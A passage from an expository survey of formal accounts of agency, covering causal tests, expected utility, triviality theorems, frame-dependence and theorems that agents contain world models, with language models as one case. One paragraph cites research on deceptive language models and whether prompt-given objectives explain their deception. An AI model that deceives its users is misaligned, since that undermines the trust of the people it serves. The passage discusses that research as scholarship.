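Kenton and colleagues also conclude that most policies produced by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, are not agents. Such a policy would change only if someone retrained it in a different environment, so they classify the training process as an agent instead.

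However, a policy with fixed weights can still respond to experience. Suppose a frozen policy plays slot machines and its input includes all the payouts so far. It can move to the better machine after a few rounds, and it would have chosen another machine if the odds had been different. Whether it adapts therefore depends on whether we look at its choices in each round, which can change, or at its rule for choosing based on the whole history, which doesn't.

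### Language models within a conversation

Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents because people usually adapt once they know that their actions have new consequences. They add that an experimenter can easily describe such a change to people. An experimenter can describe one to a language model just as easily, so a natural experiment is to do that and see whether the model acts differently.

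If the description holds for a series of tasks, we can treat it as setting the mechanism and each task as a new round, as with the slot machines. On this reading, a language model can pass the causal test without further training. One could object that the model's weights stay fixed and the description is just another input, but a spoken warning is also an input to the person who hears it.

The grid experiments of Arghal and colleagues come close to this test. Their prompt explained what keys and doors do. GPT-OSS-20B always collected the key when it needed it, and usually left it alone when there was no door. The causal test requires only that the policy change, so this difference would be enough to pass. But when two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without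 a key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to associate keys with progress in games.

Other experiments separate being told about a change from having to discover it:

- *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (2025) found that giving a model a description of how its environment works was critical in complex settings where its trained knowledge failed.
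- *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compared keeping past experience in the model's input with updating its weights. In a simulated science environment, models that kept their experience in the input looked around less, finished sooner and succeeded more often.
- *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) changed the conditions of computer tasks without telling the model. It found that whether a model recovers does not depend simply on whether it encounters the change.
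- *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used a card-sorting task in which the rule changes without warning. The errors were more often perseverative, meaning that the model kept to an old rule, than random or inattentive.

Training also makes a difference. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) includes two sample runs in which a tool returned an error message that it now required a different setting. A model trained by reinforcement learning changed the setting, while one trained to imitate examples ignored the message. Language models may therefore be too varied for a single verdict on whether they are agents.

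A model that passes the causal test may still be pursuing someone else's goal. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself. If an experimenter puts an objective in the prompt, that objective can explain the behaviour without the model having a goal of its own. According to the paper, no known experiment on deception has ruled out this explanation. The model and its prompt together may therefore be an agent even if the model alone is not.

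Measurements by Everitt and colleagues suggest that how fully a model pursues a goal is a fairly stable property of the model, at least among those they tested. The models ranked in roughly the same order on this measure across four block-building tasks. Telling one model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed. They measured only goals stated in the prompt, and note that goals from training, such as keeping answers short, could compete with these.

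Expected utility theory raises a related problem, because a model may state consistent preferences that have little influence on its work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gave seven models pairs of writing and translation tasks that differed only in what would happen if the work succeeded. One outcome had a higher utility for the model, and judges who could not see the outcomes compared the quality of the work. The paper reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour, so a utility function that fits a model's answers may fail to predict its effort.

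The remaining verdicts depend heavily on the set-up. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring MEG reveals little unless the target lies outside the model's own text. A program that runs the model repeatedly and feeds back the results of its actions can act as a regulator, but a model that produces only one response cannot, because it has no chance to correct an error.

### Sorting the disagreements

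| Source of disagreement | Example | Once the question is precise |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal account or criterion | the jammed thermostat is bad at comfort, but is it an agent? | vanishes |
| Boundary of the system | a thermostat with or without its designers | vanishes |
| Yes-or-no or degree | a mouse that barely adapts | vanishes with a suitable cut-off |
| Behaviour or counterfactuals | a thermostat and a person at the same switch | narrows to which changes count |
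| Internals | a planner and a table of answers | remains |

Expected utility and AIXI measure how well a system does by some standard, not whether it is an agent, so the jammed thermostat can score ½ for comfort and still fail the causal test. The system's boundary is just as easy to make precise. "The thermostat is not an agent" and "the thermostat with its design process is an agent" can both be true because they describe different systems.

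Setting a cut-off for MEG is not enough to make it agree with the causal test. The working thermostat has the maximum MEG but fails the causal test, while the mouse that chooses the better side only 51% of the time passes with almost no MEG. Any cut-off low enough to include the mouse would therefore also include the thermostat.

The conflict disappears if we apply both accounts to the same situations. Suppose the heater's wiring is reversed half the time, and the system can find out when. The thermostat now makes the right choice for comfort only half the time, so its MEG falls from 0.69 to 0. A person at the switch who adapts to the wiring still scores 0.69. With a cut-off just above 0, MEG agrees with the causal test about the thermostat, the person and the mouse. This assumes that the goal stays the same, because the thermostat scores 0.69 again if the observer allows a goal of comfort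 with one wiring and discomfort with the other.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also combines degrees of agency with a counterfactual condition. It treats agency as a spectrum but excludes thermostats because they could not adapt if their actions led to different outcomes.

The observer still has to decide which changes to include. A thermostat copes with colder weather but not with reversed wiring. A person copes with reversed wiring only after noticing it or hearing about it. A language model may adapt to a change described in its prompt but miss one it has to discover. The causal definition permits any change to a mechanism, but no real system adapts to all of them. Two observers who choose different changes can therefore disagree about the same system, even if they use the same definition and boundary.

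The accounts also disagree about how a system must produce its behaviour to count as an agent. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) requires an agent to build a model of the world, use it to compare the consequences of different actions, and reliably take the best one. This excludes thermostats, which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's well-known artificial intelligence textbook counts as the simplest kind of agent.

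Suppose a controller has a six-entry table that gives the right setting for a cold or a warm room when the heater's wiring is normal, reversed or disconnected. If the controller can detect the wiring, it can adapt to all three conditions and pass the causal test for these changes without comparing the consequences of any action. Adlam and colleagues answer a similar objection by saying that such a table would be impossibly large in a complex environment. This explains why capable systems are unlikely to work that way, but it doesn't settle whether the six-entry controller is an agent.

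*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) combines the intentional stance with evidence about a policy's internals. Arghal and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind for a language model. On average, 58% of the model's mistakes on the real grid were optimal moves on the map they decoded from its internal activity. But in their preliminary tests, changing the activity in one layer at a time did not alter the model's moves. The model may therefore contain the information in the map without using it to choose its moves.

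Observers who agree that something is an agent may still disagree about its goal. For example, a thermostat in a room that is always cold would behave the same way whether its goal was a comfortable temperature or maximum heat. Warming the room would distinguish between these two goals, but other goals would still fit the thermostat's behaviour.

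## Why any behaviour can be described as pursuing a goal

The behaviour of any system, even a jammed thermostat, can be described as pursuing a goal. An observer who knows a system's whole policy can write down a utility function that gives 1 to every history the policy could produce and 0 to all others. Following the policy then has an expected utility of 1, the highest possible, so the system maximises expected utility.

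Suppose a heater runs for two steps in a room that is first cold and then warm. The table shows the utility functions that this recipe gives for three policies.

| Outputs | Made for tracking | Made for reversed | Made for always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, off | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| off, on | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| on, on | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| off, off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The noisy heater can produce any of these four histories, so its own utility function assigns 1 to all four. Every policy is then optimal, so the function can't be used to predict what the heater will do.

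This is a problem for the coherence argument, which concludes that capable machines will act as expected-utility maximisers. If a utility function may depend on whole histories, every machine already acts as one, including a robot that only twitches. Even the job candidate who pays the dean $60 to get back the original contract maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to that exact series of exchanges and 0 to any other.

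A notion of goal-directedness that fits any behaviour can't imply danger, because some behaviour is harmless. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* sets out this objection and replies that a theory can allow every behaviour and still make some more likely than others, just as a loaded die can produce any sequence of rolls but not with equal probability. But the axioms don't determine which utility functions machines are likely to have, so the reply also needs outside information, such as how developers train the machines.

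Economists face the same difficulty. Zambrano (2005) considered an analyst who sees only a decision maker's sequence of actions and knows nothing about their payoffs or beliefs. Any sequence could then come from someone who maximises utility over time. How much the theory of utility maximisation predicts depends on what the analyst already knows about the problem.

### Systems that are optimal for some task

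McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove a similar result in a different framework. They define a task, which they call a "teleo-environment", as an environment that also produces a success signal on some steps. The system cannot see this signal. A policy is optimal for a task if no other policy has a higher chance of succeeding at least once. The task's environment need not resemble the system's real surroundings, because it represents what the system supposedly believes about them.

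Two results follow:

- Every policy is optimal for some task.
- A policy is uniquely optimal for some task exactly when it is deterministic.

Every policy is optimal for a task in which success never happens, since all policies have the same chance of success, 0. For any deterministic policy, McGregor and colleagues construct a task for which only that policy is optimal, by checking whether a system follows it. At each step, the environment returns a random input and gives success with probability ¾. The first time the system's output differs from the policy's, the system enters a "doom" environment, where no success occurs from the next step on.

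Suppose the policy under test is "always on". The probability that an always-on heater has not succeeded after n steps is (¼)ⁿ, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. A tracking heater that starts with "on" and then follows its last reading will output "off" after the first warm one. It will probably have succeeded by then, but has a 1 in 28 chance of never succeeding. Any other policy that differs from "always on" runs a similar risk, because the random inputs may lead it to give a wrong output before it succeeds.

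Any value strictly between 0 and 1 would work in place of ¾. If success were certain on the first step, later outputs would make no difference, and many policies would be equally good. McGregor and colleagues prove more generally that a task with a uniquely optimal policy must never let the system become certain that it has succeeded. Every input must also be possible at every point while the system follows the policy. Otherwise, policies could differ in situations that never arise and still be equally good.

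A random policy can't be uniquely optimal. For example, a heater that tosses a fair coin to choose its first output is an even mixture of a heater that starts with "on" and one that starts with "off". Its chance of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well.

The only special feature of optimal behaviour that an observer could test for is that the policy is deterministic. McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and see it as a challenge for the method of Orseau and colleagues, which tries to separate agents from devices by their behaviour. They concede that it will rarely be useful to explain a system's behaviour by saying it believes any other action would end all hope of success. Their framework identifies which interpretations are consistent but does not yet rank them.

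### Whether simplicity can pick out the goal

A reward of zero everywhere is an even simpler goal, and it fits every policy because every policy is optimal for it, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to infer a reward function from optimal behaviour and characterised all the reward functions that fit a given policy, which always include the zero reward.

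Requiring a goal to predict behaviour excludes zero reward, but not a utility function built to fit a particular deterministic policy. Every policy is optimal under zero reward, so zero reward predicts nothing and its maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is 0. The utility function built to fit the policy predicts every output, so its MEG is the maximum.

A natural response is to require that describing behaviour in terms of a goal also make the description shorter. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* gives the example of sending someone a program that predicts what a twitching robot will do. The program could print "it twitches again" repeatedly, or it could model the universe and find the action that maximises a utility function assigning 1 to the actual consequences of the twitching. The second version would be longer and predict no better, so we have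 no reason to describe the robot as having a goal.

This comparison can show that a system is better described without a goal, but choosing among goals is harder. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a "planner". The planner is whatever turns the reward function into a policy, including all the person's biases. The same policy can come from very different pairs, as a working thermostat illustrates:

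| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the best action | 1 for comfort |
| Takes the worst action | −1 for comfort |
| Takes the best action | 1 for doing what the thermostat does |
| Follows the thermostat's policy whatever the reward | 0 |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program. Any pair of planner and reward determines the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The last two pairs in the table come close to this limit because they require only the policy and a few short instructions. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a person's goals and biases will be more complicated than these degenerate pairs. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds very little length, so a pair with the opposite goal is always about as simple as the pair with the true one.

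The argument is partly informal because it assumes a "reasonable" programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program, just as one can choose a reference machine that favours a particular policy on the Legg–Hutter measure. But choosing a language for that reason would mean deciding in advance which pair is sensible.

More observation doesn't solve the problem either, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that an observer can recover the reward, apart from a constant, if the planner balances reward against randomness in a known way and the observer sees it act on the same reward in two sufficiently different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that without some such assumption about the planner or the reward, an observer can't infer what a person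 wants from their behaviour. They suggest that people do make such assumptions, since people often agree about when someone is being irrational.

### Agents and devices that imitate each other

An observer who considers every possible program will have trouble using simplicity to separate agents from devices. Orseau and colleagues point out that the devices under a universal prior include an interpreter for agents, a program that takes a goal and works out the best actions. Anyone can therefore describe an agent as a device by writing down its goal and adding the interpreter. This adds only the interpreter's length to the description, however complicated the goal is and however long the system runs.

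Suppose the interpreter is 20 bits long. The device mixture then gives any record at least 2^(−20), or about a millionth, of the probability that the agent mixture gives it. If "agent" and "device" start equally likely, the odds in favour of "agent" can never exceed about a million to one. Any device can also be described as an agent with the goal "output whatever this program outputs", which adds a fixed number of bits to the description. The odds therefore stay within fixed limits however much evidence arrives, and those limits depend on the reference machine. If the only devices were simple habits, a mouse that kept following the cheese from side to side would raise the odds without limit.

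Models of computation can also imitate each other, which is why the definitions of computability agree. That agreement was a success because Church and Turing were trying to capture the same thing in two ways. An observer of agency wants to distinguish agents from non-agents, and the same kind of imitation makes that harder.

Without restrictions, several definitions of agency agree on which systems are agents, but only because they count every system as one, even a falling stone. Every policy maximises some utility function over histories and is optimal for some task. Over a fixed number of steps, every policy is also what AIXI would do on some reference machine. These definitions are all too broad, whereas Kreisel warned that equivalent definitions of computability might all leave out the same functions.

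### What each remedy adds

Each of the proposed remedies excludes some trivial goals or trivial agents, but the observer has to make a further choice to apply it.

| Remedy | What it can exclude | What the observer must choose |
|---|---|---|
| A short list of goals | goals invented to fit the behaviour | the list |
| Goals that ignore the system's own actions | "do what this device does" | what counts as an action |
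| A prior that penalises slow programs | devices that contain a slow planner | how to charge for computation |
| A test of adaptation | systems that act the same when their actions have new effects | which effects to change |
| A limit on memory | goals that check a long list of responses | how much memory, and for what |

The grid experiments of Orseau and colleagues used a short list of goals, the four balloons. This may be why the triangle that followed walls was classified as a device rather than an agent.

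Some policies have no informative goal if goals must ignore the system's actions. *A simple toy coherence theorem* considers values that depend only on the final state of the world. Suppose a system can reach either state A or state B from each of two situations, and it goes to A from one and to B from the other. No values make both choices strictly best. The behaviour fits only if A and B are valued equally, and equal values don't predict which one the system will choose. The claim that a system has an informative goal of this kind is therefore not trivial. But the line between actions and results is not always obvious. The position of a robot's arm is part of the state of the world, so a goal about where the arm ends up could still fit some twitching. Some goals, such as a dancer's, are also mostly about the actions themselves.

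Penalising slow programs counts against describing an agent as a device, because the device has to spend time planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest doing this with the speed prior, a computable relative of the universal prior that takes running time into account. They also note that their agent description isn't penalised for planning time, so the penalty may fall too heavily on devices, and then everything may look like an agent. To correct this, they propose counting the length of each goal twice. A goal of 10 bits would then have a weight of about one in a million instead of one in a thousand. This might restore the balance, but the theory gives no reason to double the length rather than, say, triple it.

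A test of adaptation checks whether a system changes its output when the effects of that output change, and does not depend on a short description. A system whose only goal is to output "on" will do so whatever "on" does to the room, so it fails the test even though the goal predicts its behaviour perfectly. The observer must still decide which effects to change in the test.

No random policy is uniquely optimal among all policies, but a random policy can be uniquely optimal among policies without memory. McGregor and colleagues give an example based on a puzzle about an absent-minded driver, who needs to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether the first has already gone by. Always turning off leads to the wrong exit, and never turning off misses both. If the driver turns off with probability p at each exit, the chance of success is (1 − p)p, which is highest at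 p = ½.

Limiting the memory of the systems under comparison thus lets goals single out more policies. Any policy still under comparison that a goal could single out before can still be singled out, because a policy that beats every other policy also beats those with little memory. Limiting the memory of the task would be more restrictive, because the task that tests a policy has to track what the policy would do next, and so needs about as much memory as a device that follows the policy. If tasks may use much less memory than the systems they explain, complicated systems can no longer have a made-to-measure task. McGregor and colleagues also suspect that limits on computation may show which interpretations are better, but they have only begun to explore this.

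The remedies can give different results for the same system. For the thermostat that is jammed "on", the goal "as hot as possible" is about the room, not the thermostat's output, so a rule against goals about actions does not exclude it. A list of goals excludes it if the list contains only comfort, but not if it also contains heat. The thermostat fails the adaptation test whichever list is used, because it would stay "on" even if that setting started to cool the room.

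### The argument that agency depends on a frame

Abel and colleagues treat this need for choices as a fact about agency itself. They adapt four conditions for agency, largely from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's definition, and argue that an observer must make a further commitment to apply each one.

| Condition | What the observer must fix | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system is an individual | its boundary | a person using a stick, with or without the stick |
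| It is the source of its actions | the causal variables | a bird flapping its wings, or a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over |
| It has a goal | what counts as meaningful | a rock whose goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock |
| It adapts its outputs to pursue the goal | which changes count | a fixed policy whose output changes with its input |

In a learning program built on a neural network, the "agent" might be the whole network or only its last few layers, with the earlier layers treated as part of the environment. Abel and colleagues cite Nan Jiang's result that moving this boundary can change quantities such as the optimal policy. For the source of action, they rely on Kenton and colleagues' observation that whether a causal model contains an agent depends on the choice of variables.

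Abel and colleagues base their argument about goals on the triviality results. Every behaviour is optimal under a reward that is always zero, so an observer needs some principle to tell meaningful goals from meaningless ones. They mention Occam's razor as one such principle, but Armstrong and Mindermann, whom they cite, argue that it is not enough.

On adaptation, Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A fixed policy, for example, may be adaptive if any change in its output counts, but not if only a change in its rule counts. Since agency requires all four conditions, they conclude that agency also depends on the frame.

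They describe the argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof to later work. A proof would have to fill a gap in the last step, because a combination of relative conditions need not be relative. For example, whether a town is north or south of you depends on where you are, but it is never both, wherever you are. Similarly, a falling stone might fail at least one of the four conditions in every reasonable frame.

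The claims about the separate conditions also cover only some systems. Abel and colleagues claim that in some cases the choice of variables decides whether a system is the source of its actions, and that many systems are adaptive in one frame and not in another. All frames could still agree about other systems. Even if an observer always needs a frame, as they argue, whether a system meets a condition may not always depend on which frame the observer chooses.

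### Relative without being arbitrary

Abel and colleagues call the commitments in a frame "arbitrary", but physics has many quantities that depend on a frame without being arbitrary. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train travelling at 30 has a velocity of 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one figure into the other. Two passengers also differ in velocity by the same amount in both frames. (Near the speed of light the rule is more complicated, but it is still exact.)

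Similarly, *(Quantum) reference frames, relational observables, gauge reduction and physical interpretation* (2026) recovers the well-known fact that the Hamiltonian, which represents a system's energy, depends on the frame, and derives the transformations between frames. In *No classical particle limit for massless quanta* (2026), what counts as a measurement of a particle's position and momentum also depends on the frame. But once a physicist has chosen one frame, exactly one transformation from a known group leads to each of the others.

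Nobody has a rule like this for agency as a whole. If a thermostat fails the causal test, we can't calculate from that whether the thermostat and its designers together would pass. We would have to find out what the designers would have done. Likewise, if a jammed thermostat scores 0 for comfort, we can't infer much about how it will score for another goal.

Some parts of a frame cause fewer problems. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number changes neither the preferences it represents nor the MEG of a system that pursues it, so the choice of scale is as harmless as the choice between metres and feet. The choice of causal variables can change the number of agents, but an observer may be able to follow the change, because the condition that Jørgensen and colleagues place on coarse models can connect a description with two agents to a description with one.

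Observers might also rank two systems the same way even when they disagree about whether each one passes. Suppose a person operating a heater switch adapts to every change that a thermostat adapts to, and also to reversed wiring. Then the person passes whenever the thermostat does, whichever changes an observer decides to count. Some pairs of systems can't be ranked this way. A bacterium adjusts to sugar and a language model adjusts to a new instruction, but neither can make the other's adjustment.

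Even a claim that something holds in every frame needs a limit on which frames are allowed. In physics, the simplest laws of motion hold in inertial frames, where an object with no forces on it keeps a constant velocity, and this condition does not depend on anyone's interests. Following Dennett, Abel and colleagues suggest that observers of agency might choose frames by how well they predict or explain. But a biologist and a control engineer may want to predict different things, so they could choose different frames under this principle.

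*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) tries to depend less on the observer. It argues that modelling agents from outside may give different results depending on the level of agency the observer assumes. It instead looks for a mechanism inside the system that initiates action and follows coarse-grained laws independent of the laws of the system's parts. This could explain where an action comes from without reference to an observer's goals for the system. However, the paper does not try to explain how a system determines its own boundary, so at least one of the four choices remains.

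## Theorems that connect the accounts

The best evidence that the accounts of agency converge comes from theorems that link one account to another. The links differ in strength:

- Two definitions may have the same extension, as the definitions of computability do.
- One definition may imply another without the reverse holding, as Martin-Löf randomness implies Schnorr randomness.
- One account may be readable in the terms of another. An observer can then translate between them, but usually has to supply something extra, such as a goal or a set of beliefs.

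Two results described earlier each show that two descriptions fit exactly the same things, but neither result separates agents from other things. McGregor and colleagues proved that the uniquely optimal policies are exactly the deterministic ones, which include the policy of a jammed thermostat. The 2025 good regulator theorem shows that the successful regulators are exactly the systems that an observer can interpret as holding suitable beliefs, and these include a doorstop.

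### Undominated rules and Bayesian rules

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald studied rules for making decisions from uncertain data. One rule dominates another if its expected loss is no higher in any state of the world and lower in at least one. Wald's complete class theorems connect undominated rules with Bayesian rules, which minimise expected loss under some assignment of probabilities to the states.

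Suppose a heater's thermometer gives the right reading 80% of the time, and each wrong setting of the heater costs 1.

| Rule | Expected loss if the room is cold | Expected loss if the room is warm |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the thermometer | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Do the opposite | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Always on | 0 | 1 |
| Always off | 1 | 0 |

Following the thermometer dominates doing the opposite. It also dominates tossing a coin to choose between "always on" and "always off", which has an expected loss of 0.5 in either state. Each of the three undominated rules in the table is best for some belief about the room. Following the thermometer is best for someone who gives a cold room a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. "Always on" is best above that range and "always off" below it.

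With finitely many states, and under mild technical conditions, every undominated rule is Bayesian. With infinitely many states, some undominated rules are only limits of Bayesian ones. Conversely, a Bayesian rule is undominated if its probabilities don't rule out any state, but it can be dominated if they do. For example, someone certain that a room is cold expects to lose nothing by ignoring a perfect thermometer, but following the reading would do equally well in a cold room and better in a warm one.

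These theorems come close to showing that the undominated rules are exactly the Bayesian ones. However, they take the losses and the list of states as given, and under them the jammed thermostat still qualifies as a Bayesian reasoner that strongly expects cold. Lengthening the list of states also tends to leave more rules undominated. In studying Pareto optimality, Leike and Hutter found that no policy is dominated when the list contains every computable environment.

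### Reading beliefs into a machine

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, begin with a machine whose internal workings are known. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a task in which the decision maker earns rewards that depend on a hidden state and receives only clues about that state. An observer chooses a POMDP and assigns a belief about its hidden state to each internal state of the machine. The machine counts as solving the POMDP if it meets two conditions:

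1. After every input that the POMDP allows, the machine's new internal state corresponds to the belief that Bayes' rule prescribes.
2. Every output is the best action given the current belief.

The paper illustrates this with a problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine stores a number between 0 and 1, which the observer interprets as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. It outputs 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. If the number is 0, the machine outputs 1. An input of 1 then changes the number to 0.25, the value Bayes' rule gives, so the machine next outputs 2.

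Orseau and colleagues compare how well different descriptions predict a system, whereas Biehl and Virgo check only whether a description is consistent. The beliefs that such a description attributes to a machine may be wrong about its real surroundings, and the machine never receives the rewards in the description. Unlike the causal definition, Biehl and Virgo's also does not depend on how the machine came to exist.

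An observer can read any deterministic machine this way. The observer can let the hidden state be a copy of the machine's internal state, assume that the machine always knows it, and reward whatever output the machine gives. Both conditions then hold for a jammed thermostat as well as for Sondik's machine. The definition is therefore informative only when the observer has an independent reason for choosing a particular POMDP.

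McGregor and colleagues connect optimal behaviour with Bayesian reasoning without looking inside the system. If a policy is optimal for a task, the rest of the policy after one step is optimal for an updated version of the task. The update resembles Bayes' rule, except that it also assumes the system has not yet succeeded, since only the first success counts. The result can fail if the policy is optimal only among those with limited memory.

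### Two meanings of an internal model

Control engineers and cognitive scientists both talk about internal models. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether the two fields mean the same thing by the term. Its version of the principle assumes that a controller eventually brings the whole system to its target and keeps it there, and that from then on the controller can run without using any input.

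Suppose a factory machine cycles through stages 1, 2, 3 and 4, and gives off heat in stages 1 and 3. Once the room is at its target temperature, a cooler can keep it there by alternating between "cool" and "rest". Each setting matches two of the machine's stages, and the cooler changes setting whenever the machine changes stage. In control theory, this makes the cooler a model of the machine.

Baltieri and colleagues prove that any such model also has a Bayesian interpretation. The belief assigned to "cool" is that the machine is in stage 1 or 3, and the belief assigned to "rest" is that it is in stage 2 or 4. Each belief is a set of possible stages without probabilities, and the beliefs change correctly as the machine runs.

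Not every Bayesian reasoner can be obtained from a control model, because the beliefs obtained from a control model never overlap and never depend on new observations. A detective who revises a theory with each clue, for example, is a Bayesian reasoner but not a model of this kind. The assumptions also exclude many working controllers, such as those that must keep reacting to their input to stay within an acceptable range in a noisy environment. To conclude that the controller models its environment alone, rather than the whole system including itself, one must also assume that each state of the environment eventually goes with exactly one state of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify.

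### World models from many goals

An observer can assign beliefs and utilities even to a policy that acts at random. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) therefore ask what a system must have learned about its real environment to perform well. Their systems take as input a goal, which is either a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. The goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

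They assume that the system sees the full state of its environment, that it can get from any state to any other, and that its policy is deterministic. They also assume that its chance of achieving each goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Under these assumptions, anyone who can query the policy can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The estimate's error is at most:

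√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.007 at depth 10,001. The system has learned a world model in the sense that its policy contains all these probabilities.

In the proof, an investigator obtains the probabilities by offering the system bets. Suppose that turning on a heater in a cold room warms it within an hour with probability 0.7, and that the room always cools down again afterwards. The investigator, who does not know this probability, gives the system a goal with two options. The system can press the left button and then try the heater ten times, succeeding if the room warms at most k times, or it can press the right button and do the same, succeeding if the room warms more than k times.

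| k | Chance of success with left | Chance of success with right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

An optimal system changes from right to left between k = 6 and k = 7, so the investigator can infer that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 tries per bet, the range narrows to between 0.694 and 0.704. If δ is 0.5, the system may press either button when k is 6 or 7 but must still choose correctly at 5 and 8, so the investigator's estimate is less precise.

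Richens and colleagues tested a version of this procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents trained on more experience could handle deeper goals, and the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still recovered an accurate model because the agents did well on average.

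The result does not extend to short-sighted agents, which care only about the state immediately after their next action. To warm a room with its next action, such an agent needs to know only that "on" is more likely to work than "off". It would make the same choice whether the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.1 or 0.99 and 0.98. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can derive any useful limit on the probabilities from the policy of an optimal short-sighted agent.

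Most of the eight test systems fall outside the theorem for the simpler reason that they do not take a goal as an input. A thermostat and a Go network, for example, each do only one job. A language model comes closest, since users can give it goals in a prompt, but the theorem would apply only if the model were reliable enough across many long tasks.

Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that the policy contains a world model, not that the system plans with it. A huge table listing the best action for every history and goal would contain the same world model, so the theorem cannot settle whether such a table is an agent.

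### Causal models from many environments

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) earlier studied systems that keep one goal while the environment changes. Its idea of an agent as a goal-directed system that adapts comes from Dennett and from Kenton and colleagues.

In the paper's example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment, and must judge each patient's risk without a period of trial and error. The theorem assumes that someone tells the system what has changed, that the utility function is known, and that the best decision sometimes depends on the environment. It also assumes that the system's decisions don't affect the environment, as when a doctor only assesses risk.

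If the system makes optimal decisions under every change in a broad class, an investigator can reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that influence its utility. As with the heater bets, the investigator mixes two changes in different proportions and finds the proportion at which the best decision switches. The method fails only for rare, finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable affects how widely an outcome varies but not its average. If the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly inaccurate and may lack some weak causal links.

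Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions after any such change. An accurate causal model therefore carries the same information as good decisions under all the changes. As definitions, the two would still apply to different systems, because a system could contain the model and never use it to decide anything.

The causal definition of an agent is also much weaker than the theorem's premise. The mouse that chooses the better side 51% of the time passes the causal test, but its decisions are too poor to reveal much about its environment. Passing the test therefore does not imply having a causal model.

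Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than adapting to new goals. A system can pursue many goals in a room if it knows how the temperature and the thermometer reading change together. If someone holds a match to the thermometer, the system also needs to know that the room's temperature affects the reading and not the other way round.

### Results from 2026

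Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions about world models. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows the system to act at random if δ is below ½. The limit is needed because a system that tossed a coin for every bet would always achieve at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing about any world model.

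Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough for deterministic systems. For example, an optimal system would choose to bet on the heater warming the room three times in a row (probability 0.34) over it failing once (0.3), and on one failure over four successes in a row (0.24). These two choices alone place the heater's probability of success between 0.68 and 0.72.

The theorem holds even if the system gets the same observation in every state. Such a blind system needs knowledge only to place its bet. The goals have no deadline, so it can then act at random until it has completed all the tries. The goals are about the hidden states, so the system may achieve one without ever finding out. If the goals were about observations, a blind system could be optimal while knowing nothing about its environment.

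*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that a system performs well on average and derives what it must remember. Suppose a heater's wiring is sometimes reversed, and only past readings reveal when. Turning the heater on makes the room warm with probability 0.9 if the wiring is normal and 0.1 if it is reversed. A device that remembers only the latest reading must bet the same way in both cases. If the two cases are equally common, it wins half its bets, while a device that remembered the wiring would win 90%. Any device that reliably wins more than half must therefore remember something about the wiring. Nayebi likens such lasting internal variables to a functional ingredient of emotion, but does not claim that the device feels anything.

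Yes-or-no bets show which outcome the system considers more likely, but in general they do not show how likely. Nayebi measures this by having the system choose between a bet on the outcome and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varying that chance. Decision theorists measure utilities in much the same way.

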